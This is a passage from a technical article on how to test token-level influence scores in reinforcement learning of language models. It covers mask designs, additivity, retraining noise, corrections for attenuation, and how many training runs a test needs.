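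The strongest signal comes from choosing the masks by score. A contrast test compares a run that keeps the highest-scored half of the tokens with one that keeps the lowest-scored half. If the scores follow a bell curve, the difference between the two runs, measured in standard deviations of the outcome under random masks, is about

$$1.6\, r \sqrt{n}$$

for $n$ tokens, where $r$ is the correlation between the scores and the true contributions. With 500,000 tokens and perfect scores, the difference is about 1,130 standard deviations. Even at $r = 0.1$, it is about 113.

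Because a contrast is so sensitive, it can succeed even with scores that are nearly useless for identifying individual tokens. To learn more, the researcher has to compare the measured difference with the predicted one. It is also useful to sort the tokens into ten groups by score and mask one group at a time. If the scores are good, the effects should rise steadily from the lowest group to the highest. The groups should be formed within each rollout, because otherwise the highest-scored half may consist mostly of whole rollouts whose advantages have the same sign.

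Researchers have used contrasts in supervised learning. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and measured the fall in accuracy, which tests one end of the ranking. Luo and colleagues tested both ends in their deletion experiment, and the refusal score came out the same. A contrast moves training much further from the original run than a random mask does, so a first-order prediction of its size is more likely to fail.

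### Why values from different designs are not comparable

The LDS measures how well a set of scores predicts the outcomes of one distribution of masks, so it can change with the masks even when the scores and the true effects stay the same. Consider again the method that gets the rollout totals right and spreads them evenly over the tokens, with $\mu = \sigma$, additive effects and no noise. Its LDS is 1 with whole-rollout masks and about 0.7 with independent token masks. If every mask keeps the same number of tokens per rollout, the method predicts the same outcome for every mask and has no predictive power.

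The fraction kept also matters. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the exact first-order effect of each example by differentiating through the whole training run. When they removed a random 1% of the data, its rank correlation with retraining was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model with 2 billion parameters. The correlation was lower when they removed 20%, as expected for a method that assumes small changes. But small masks also produce small differences. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 25 times smaller when masks remove 1% of the tokens than when they remove half. Ilyas and Engstrom could still measure such small differences because they fixed the initial model and the data order and made training deterministic, which eliminated seed noise.

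Moderate changes in the fraction may matter less. Park and colleagues tested TRAK on subsets of 50% and 75% of the data, and targets with a high LDS at one subset size tended to have a high LDS at the other.

Differences in what a test measures can be more serious than errors in the scores. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a simple image classifier for which influence could be calculated exactly. Removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings. The ranking by the effect of one update was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by the effect on a fully re-optimized model. Both rankings were exact, so a method that reproduced one perfectly would have failed a test based on the other. For tokens, two LDS values are comparable only if the tests used the same targets, mask design, fraction kept, denominator, number of updates and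 rule for rollouts.

### Testing additivity

The effects of tokens on one another add in a small plain gradient step, so token coupling alone does not violate additivity. Additivity fails when masking one token changes the effect of another, which can happen through the optimizer or later updates, or because the tokens are redundant.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give a compact formula for redundancy. Suppose a model learns a behavior if at least one of two groups of data is present. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal to 1 when a group is present, the outcome is

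$$v = z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2.$$

Adding the first group raises $v$ by 1 if the second is absent and has no effect if it is present. Averaged over masks that keep each group with probability $\alpha$, the effect is $1-\alpha$. This is 0.5 when masks keep half of the groups and 0.01 when they keep 99%, so no fixed score can be right for both designs.

Redundancy also limits how high an LDS can be. For a pair like this at $\alpha = 0.5$, the best possible additive scores explain two thirds of the variance in $v$, a correlation of 0.82. With four interchangeable groups, they explain 27%, a correlation of 0.52. The limits are the same if the behavior needs all the groups together instead of any one of them. If a target depends on many separate sets of this kind, every additive method would stay below the limit even if retraining had no noise.

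Published results suggest that the problem can be mild or severe. In a fine-tuning experiment on learning facts, Heidari and colleagues' model with interactions explained 67% of the variance in new subsets, compared with 58% for the best additive model. On a reasoning task they built to have strong interactions, including interactions in the model cut the prediction error by 89%.

Rank correlation does remove one kind of non-additivity. In the earlier example, where two classes of tokens each push a behavior toward its ceiling, the effects add in log-odds but not in percentage points. Converting rates to log-odds preserves their order, so without noise the measured ranks are the same on either scale.

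A direct test of additivity takes four training runs: one without a mask, one with set A masked, one with set B masked, and one with both masked. If effects add up, the effect of masking both equals the sum of the separate effects. This test doesn't use the influence scores, so it can show whether inaccurate scores are the cause of a low LDS. A more thorough version finds the additive scores that best fit the retraining results and checks how well they predict the results of new masks. Park and colleagues note that this can take tens of thousands of retrainings when the units are single examples. Heidari and colleagues could use 512 or 1,024 because they had only 24 groups. For rollouts, the test would need a similarly small number of groups, such as token types.

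### What a high, low or near-zero value would mean

A high token LDS, well above what rollout totals alone achieve on the same masks, would support the claim that the scores predict how masks of that design change the target. It would be good evidence for large differences between tokens, but not for the ranking of tokens with small effects. A method can also get a high LDS while missing almost all of a diffuse cause. Suppose 100 tokens each contribute 1 unit to the target, and the other 499,900 contribute 0.005 each. A method that scores the 100 correctly and gives the rest zero has a correlation of 0.94 under independent masks, even though the tokens scored zero account for 96% of the total effect.

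The claim also applies only to the training that the test repeated. Lee and colleagues found median LDS values of 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 training steps in their larger model. When they changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the rankings of individual blocks were almost unrelated to the original rankings, with correlations below 0.1. A high LDS from deterministic retraining therefore applies to one particular run, and is little evidence of which tokens would matter if the same training started again with another seed. A high LDS over a short window also doesn't carry over to longer periods. For a full run of their smaller model, the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, even though the method was the same apart from a step that prevented overflow.

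A low LDS, such as 0.2, could come from poor scores, non-additive effects or retraining noise. Comparing methods on the same masks can help separate these causes. On the subsets where MAGIC reached 0.57 to 0.99, Lee and colleagues also tested a simple gradient inner product from one checkpoint, and its LDS was near zero. Since MAGIC could predict the retraining results, the inner product's low LDS was due to poor scores. If every method does poorly, the comparison doesn't reveal which cause is responsible.

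An estimator with a low score can still be useful. Liu and colleagues' estimator reached only about 0.2 on the two simulated robots, but random scores gave −0.03 and −0.06. That supports using the estimator to filter large groups of data, but not to name a particular token as the cause of a behavior. A token test should also include gradient size, position and the model's uncertainty as baselines, since scores that track only one of these could also beat random ones.

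A near-zero LDS is the hardest to interpret. The tokens may still be influential, because random masks of influential tokens can all give nearly the same outcome, and the scores may still be right if the test couldn't have detected good ones. With 12 masks, a rank correlation between unrelated lists has a standard deviation of about 0.3, and Lee and colleagues' full-run values, each based on 12 subsets, were not distinguishable from zero. More masks would help, but one of the 8-billion-parameter runs described earlier took 576 GPU-hours. At that rate, 500 retrainings, the number Park and colleagues used, would take 288,000 GPU-hours. It is therefore worth first retraining with a few masks, using several seeds for each. If the outcomes differ no more between masks than between seeds, even a perfect method will have a low LDS.

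## How retraining noise limits what can be confirmed

Retraining noise is the variation in the target between runs with the same data and mask but different random seeds. Comparing one masked run with one normal run measures the effect of masking plus any difference caused by the seeds. In reinforcement learning, that difference can be large, and random token masks usually have small effects.

### Where the noise comes from

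One source of retraining noise is the sampling of rollouts. If the model draws a different token early in a response, the rest of the response changes and the reward may change too. This changes the update, and the updated model samples all later rollouts. Freezing the rollouts removes this source. Data order is another source, because it determines which version of the model answers each prompt or, with frozen rollouts, which version trains on each response.

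Hardware rounding adds differences even between runs with the same seed. The rounded sum of many numbers depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests a graphics processor handles together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, depending on which other prompts shared its batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a model's benchmark accuracy can vary with the batch size and the number of processors even when the model always picks the most likely token. The variation was much smaller with 32-bit numbers than with the usual 16-bit format.

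Software can now remove most of these rounding differences. In the LMSYS tests, two complete GRPO runs of Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, describes a similar option in verl, an open-source training library. By default, running the same configuration twice in verl can give different reward curves. The option typically slows training by 10 to 30%, and by more if a reward model does the grading. It does not work for rollouts in which the model calls external tools over several turns, because the tools' response times vary. Even with deterministic software, runs with different seeds still differ.

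The last source of noise is the evaluation. If a behavior occurs half the time, its rate measured on 20 independent prompts has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points from the choice of prompts and samples alone. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports two evaluations of the same trained model that differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Using more prompts reduces this noise but not the differences between the trained models.

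### How much reinforcement-learning runs differ

Average accuracy over many problems usually varies little between training runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found a margin of ±0.02 in the final performance projected from three independent runs. Three nearly identical runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* had average scores within about 2 points of one another, although one used a different learning rate.

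Other properties of the same models can vary much more. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, *QLPO* (2026) reports an accuracy of 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across three seeds, and an average response length of 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076. The standard deviation was therefore 12% of the average for length and less than 1% for accuracy. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), three GRPO runs solved between 7.6% and 8.7% of AIME problems with one attempt at each, but between 43.3% and 47.8% with 256 attempts.

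A behavioral effect can change sign between training seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured a "dependence gap" in models trained with two rewards, using three seeds for each. The gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with a reward for accuracy, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with a reward for faithful reasoning. All six values were statistically significant in tests on their own models. Such a test shows that the effect is real in that model, but only more training runs can show whether the reward produces it reliably.

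The most extreme spread comes from training with random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained an early version of OLMo-2 16 times on saved rollouts with randomly assigned rewards. Accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points. One run gained 66.5 points, reaching 80.0%, while the other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 points each. Random rewards are an unusual case, but the experiment shows that training on saved rollouts does not guarantee similar outcomes.

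Some setups have very little noise. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) repeated runs of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three seeds. At each learning rate that led to a collapse, all three runs collapsed at the same rollout batch, and their average rewards before then agreed to within 0.02. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise for their own setup and target.

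### How noise lowers a measured correlation

For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the important quantity is the noise-to-signal ratio λ, which is the variance of the target caused by random seeds divided by the variance caused by which data or tokens were kept. Vary and colleagues show how it affects the score. Let $F$ be the outcome of a mask averaged over all possible seeds, with variance $\sigma_F^2$ across masks, and let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance between seeds for the same mask. If the researcher retrains $R$ times per mask and averages the results, the measured outcome has variance

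$$\sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R} = \sigma_F^2\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{R}\right).$$

The noise is unrelated to the influence scores, so it leaves the covariance between predicted and measured outcomes unchanged. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and one of them has grown. The measured correlation is therefore

$$r_{\text{measured}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

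Statisticians call this attenuation. Testing more masks doesn't remove it, because it depends only on λ and on the number of seeds per mask.

Vary and colleagues measured λ with thousands of supervised retrainings. The median λ across targets was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT fine-tuned on the question-answering dataset QNLI, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows how much of the true correlation remains, with a hypothetical case for random token masks in the last row.

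| λ | 1 seed per mask | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (QNLI) | 92% | 98% | >99% |
| 0.39 (WikiText-2) | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| 3.43 (CIFAR-10) | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| 195 (token masks) | 7% | 16% | 30% |

Retraining noise also lowers published scores. TRAK's LDS of 0.27 on an image classifier was measured with five seeds per subset. If λ was 3.43 there too, the score without noise would have been about 0.35.

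### Correcting for few seeds

The correction that Vary and colleagues propose needs at least two seeds per mask. The researcher computes the variance between seeds for each mask and averages it over all masks, which gives an estimate of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The next step is to compute the variance of the masks' average outcomes and subtract the share that is due to noise:

$$\hat\sigma_F^2 = \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar f_R) - \frac{\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

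The corrected correlation uses $\hat\sigma_F$ in place of the standard deviation of the averaged outcomes. Suppose two seeds per mask give averages with a variance of 5, and the variance between seeds is 4. The signal variance is then 5 − 4/2 = 3. A measured correlation of 0.40 is therefore corrected to 0.40 × √(5/3), or about 0.52.

Correcting for attenuation is a better use of computation than averaging many seeds. With a fixed number of retrainings, using more seeds per mask reduces attenuation but leaves fewer masks. Vary and colleagues prove that, with the best balance between the two, the error bound for plain averaging shrinks with the cube root of the number of retrainings $N$. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds per mask, it shrinks with the square root. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many retrainings with plain averaging and 100 times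 as many with the correction.

They also used the estimate of λ to predict the usual five-seed score from two seeds. This was as accurate as running all five seeds and took 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. The prediction reproduces the standard score, which is itself attenuated, so that new results can be compared with older ones.

The attribution scores can also be noisy, for example because they depend on which trained model's gradients are used. Researchers often reduce this noise by averaging the scores from several models, and Vary and colleagues derive a similar formula that predicts the LDS of a large set of models from that of a small set. For rollout tokens, the models would all have to train on the same frozen rollouts, because runs that sample their own rollouts don't contain the same tokens.

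### Correcting for few masks

The rank correlation is also biased toward zero when the number of masks $M$ is small. Vary and colleagues use a classical result that the bias is $3(\tau - \rho)/(M+1)$. Here ρ is the rank correlation that infinitely many masks would give, and τ is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of masks that the scores put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. For normally distributed outcomes with ρ = 0.48, τ is 0.33, so the bias is about −0.09 with 4 masks, −0.03 with 12 and −0.004 with 100.

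An unbiased estimate combines the two measured values:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(M+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

The earlier LDS example had five subsets and a rank correlation of 0.8. The scores put eight of the ten pairs in the right order, so $\hat\tau$ is 0.6 and the corrected estimate is (6 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6)/3 = 1.0. This is a perfect correlation, even though two pairs were in the wrong order. The formula is right on average over many draws of five subsets, but the estimate from any single draw can be far off.

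In the CIFAR-10 experiment, four subsets were enough to estimate the LDS with a typical error of 3.2% of its value when the correction was applied, and 32 subsets with the correction were as good as 96 without it. Each subset's outcome was an average over 40 seeds, so four subsets required 160 retrainings. The score was also an average over 2,000 test images, which removed most of the random error and left bias as the main problem. A researcher who wants to explain one behavior has only one target. With four masks, the rank correlation between unrelated lists then has a standard deviation of 0.58, so removing a bias of 0.09 makes little difference.

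### Why the correction fails for random token masks

In the earlier example of 500-token rollouts with equal scores, token masks produced 500 times less signal variance than whole-rollout masks. Nobody appears to have measured λ for reinforcement learning with a language model. For illustration, suppose λ is 0.39 with whole-rollout masks, as in the WikiText-2 experiment, and the noise is the same with token masks. Then λ rises to 195 with token masks. With one seed per mask, scores with a true LDS of 0.8 would have a measured LDS of about 0.06. Distinguishing that from zero with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 2,400 masks.

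The variance correction can't fix such a test. Suppose the signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 195, and the researcher retrains twice for each of 100 masks. The averaged outcomes then have a variance of 98.5, of which 97.5 is noise. The researcher has to estimate both numbers from the data, and for normally distributed outcomes each estimate has a standard error of about 14. Their difference, the estimated signal variance, should be 1 but has a standard error of about 20, so it is negative almost half the time. When it is negative, the basic algorithm returns a correlation of zero. When it is positive, it is usually many times too large, which makes the corrected correlation too small.

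Even a researcher who knew the signal variance exactly would learn little, because the corrected correlation would be too imprecise. The measured correlation would be about 0.08, with a standard error of 0.10. Correcting for attenuation removes the bias by multiplying the correlation by 9.9, but it also multiplies the standard error by 9.9, which gives 0.8 with a standard error of 1.0.

Vary and colleagues guarded against very small or negative estimates of the signal variance by never letting the estimate fall below a quarter of the variance of the averaged outcomes. The correction can therefore at most double the measured correlation, which is enough only if λ/R is 3 or less. All three of their datasets met this condition with two seeds. At λ = 195 and two seeds, λ/R is 97.5, so doubling the expected measured correlation of 0.08 gives only 0.16 when the true value is 0.8. Bringing λ/R down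 to 3 would take 65 seeds per mask.

Improving the mask design helps more than adding seeds. If the tokens in each span of 25 have equal scores, masking spans instead of single tokens reduces λ from 195 to 7.8, and the correlation measured with one seed is then 34% of its true value instead of 7%. With two seeds, λ/R falls to 3.9, and with three it falls within the range of the safeguard.

### What collapsed runs do to the statistics

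The variance correction works with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation $r$ and doesn't require normally distributed outcomes. Vary and colleagues need that assumption to convert the result into the rank correlation that the LDS uses:

$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi} \arcsin\!\left(\frac{r}{2}\right).$$

The formula holds if the predicted and measured outcomes follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Across 220 combinations of dataset, attribution method and number of seeds, the average scores were within 0.006 of the values expected under this assumption. More detailed checks showed that the data departed from it, especially on WikiText-2.

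When some reinforcement-learning runs collapse, the outcomes form two clusters instead of one bell curve. Li and colleagues trained only on tokens with high attention entropy, and 5 of 8 runs collapsed. The standard deviation was 10.6 points across all runs but 0.8 among those that didn't collapse, so the collapses increased the noise variance about 170-fold. With two seeds per mask, the average outcomes would cluster near 14%, 25% and 36% when both, one or neither of the runs collapsed. The ranking of the masks would mostly reflect which ones had runs that collapsed by chance, and the conversion formula would no longer apply.

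Rare collapses also make the noise variance hard to estimate. If one run in fifty collapses, a handful of runs determine the estimate, and a second set of retrainings could give a very different value. Rare successes cause the same problem, like the one run in 16 that produced nearly all the gain from random rewards. It makes sense to report the share of collapsed runs for each mask alongside the average over all runs.

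### How many runs one mask needs

Many researchers will want to test one particular mask, such as the trigger tokens of a planted behavior. They can train several masked runs and several normal runs and compare the averages. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the true masking effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

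runs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call the power of the test.

The behavior rates of Nautiyal's three seeds had a standard deviation of 0.3, and the smallest effect of removing the boosted rollouts in the earlier setup was 0.15. With these values, $n$ is about 63 runs per arm, so the comparison takes 126 training runs. Measuring the behavior on more prompts would hardly help, because using only 20 prompts accounts for less than a tenth of the variance between seeds. Even with unlimited prompts, the comparison would need about 58 runs per arm.

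With three runs per arm, a common number in published work, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.15 only about 9% of the time. The measured difference between the arms would have to be at least 0.48 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would be more than three times the true effect.

The figure of 63 is uncertain because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The true standard deviation could be as low as 0.16 if outcomes are roughly normal, and as high as 0.5, the maximum for a rate between 0 and 1. The required number of runs per arm then ranges from about 17 to 175. This number depends only on the ratio of the effect to the standard deviation, so detecting an accuracy change of 0.25 points when the standard deviation is 0.5 points also takes 63 runs per arm. If masking a single token has an effect of one hundredth of a standard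 deviation, detecting it takes about 157,000 runs per arm.

Sharing seeds between the two arms can reduce these numbers. The researcher trains the runs in pairs, one masked and one normal, with the same data order and the same random numbers for sampling. If the outcomes within a pair have a correlation of $c$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-c)$, so the 63 pairs fall to about 32 when $c$ is 0.5 and to about 7 when it is 0.9. The sampling software has to tie each random choice to the seed, as LMSYS does, so that the same text and seed always produce the same next token. But the mask changes the model slightly, so the same random number eventually selects a different token. If this happens once in 10,000 tokens, only about half of 7,000-token responses stay identical. After the first different token, the two runs apply the same random numbers to different text, receive different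 rewards and make different updates, so their outcomes become less and less correlated. Frozen rollouts prevent this divergence, but training can also amplify small differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on. Shared seeds should therefore help most when the mask starts late and the remaining run is short.

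### One particular run or the average run

Fixing the seed completely removes the noise, but it also changes the question. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of an attribution method into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f),$$

where $\hat f$ is the predicted outcome for a given choice of training data, $f$ is the outcome of one training run, and the expectation is over seeds. A better method can reduce the first part but not the second, which comes from randomness in training. When all randomness is fixed, the second part is zero. The method then predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different data, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. The usual LDS instead concerns the average outcome over seeds.

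The effect of masking tokens in one run can differ greatly from the average effect over seeds. Masking a set of tokens might lower a behavior rate by 0.30 in the original run but by only 0.02 on average, because the original run happened to depend on those tokens. The effect in the original run helps explain why an existing model behaves as it does, while the average helps decide whether to mask such tokens in the next training run. Averaging perfect single-model scores over many seeds gives the average effect, but that average doesn't determine the effect in any one run. In reinforcement learning, the seeds can vary only after the rollout that contains the masked tokens, since a run with a different seed from the start would never have sampled that rollout.

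For a fixed seed, Ilyas and Engstrom require training to be smooth, which roughly means that doubling a small change in a data weight doubles the change in the outcome. Sampling fresh rollouts breaks this condition. Suppose the model chooses "so" if its probability exceeds the random number 0.503, and "but" otherwise. If a mask raises the probability of "so" from 0.500 to 0.502, the model still chooses "but". If the mask raises it to 0.504, the model writes a different response and the rest of the run changes. A first-order score for a fixed seed can't predict such a jump. However, the chance of choosing "so", averaged over random numbers, rises smoothly with its probability. Frozen rollouts are therefore better suited to studying the effect for a fixed seed, and fresh rollouts to studying the average effect.

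First-order predictions can fail over a long run even with frozen data and a fixed seed. In Lee and colleagues' smaller model, the gradient of the target with respect to the model's earlier parameters grew by 0.4 to 0.5% for each training step it was traced back, doubling about every 150 steps. Over the full run of 30,518 steps, it became too large for the number format, and 45% of the scores were not finite numbers.

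Broad categories of data can have more stable effects than individual pieces. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the block rankings did not hold, but the same kinds of data still produced the most extreme scores. They also removed each kind of data and retrained with three seeds. Without worked examples, the larger model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks. This suggests that in rollouts, the average effect of a token type may be measurable even when the effect of a single token varies from seed to seed.

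### What a null result means

Suppose a researcher retrains once for each of 100 random token masks and measures an LDS of 0.02. If the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.39, scores with a true LDS of 0.8 should give a measured LDS of about 0.68, so the result is strong evidence that the scores are not that good. If the ratio is 195, the same scores should give only about 0.06. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of 0.10, so a measured LDS of 0.02 is almost equally likely whether the true LDS is 0.8 or 0.

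A null result for a single mask is also ambiguous. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.3, a measured effect of 0.02 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to +0.39. That interval includes zero, but also effects larger than any that Nautiyal measured. A null result is evidence that the tokens had little influence only if its interval excludes the effect that the scores predict.

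For random masks, a researcher can compare the effects of masks and seeds by retraining with every mask under two independent seeds and correlating the two sets of outcomes. Only the masks are common to both sets, so the expected correlation is $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.72 at λ = 0.39, 0.23 at λ = 3.43 and 0.005 at λ = 195. Its square root is the highest correlation with single-seed outcomes that any scores could achieve. If the two sets correlate strongly but the LDS is near zero, either the scores are wrong or the tokens' effects aren't additive. If the two sets barely correlate, the experiment has not tested the scores.
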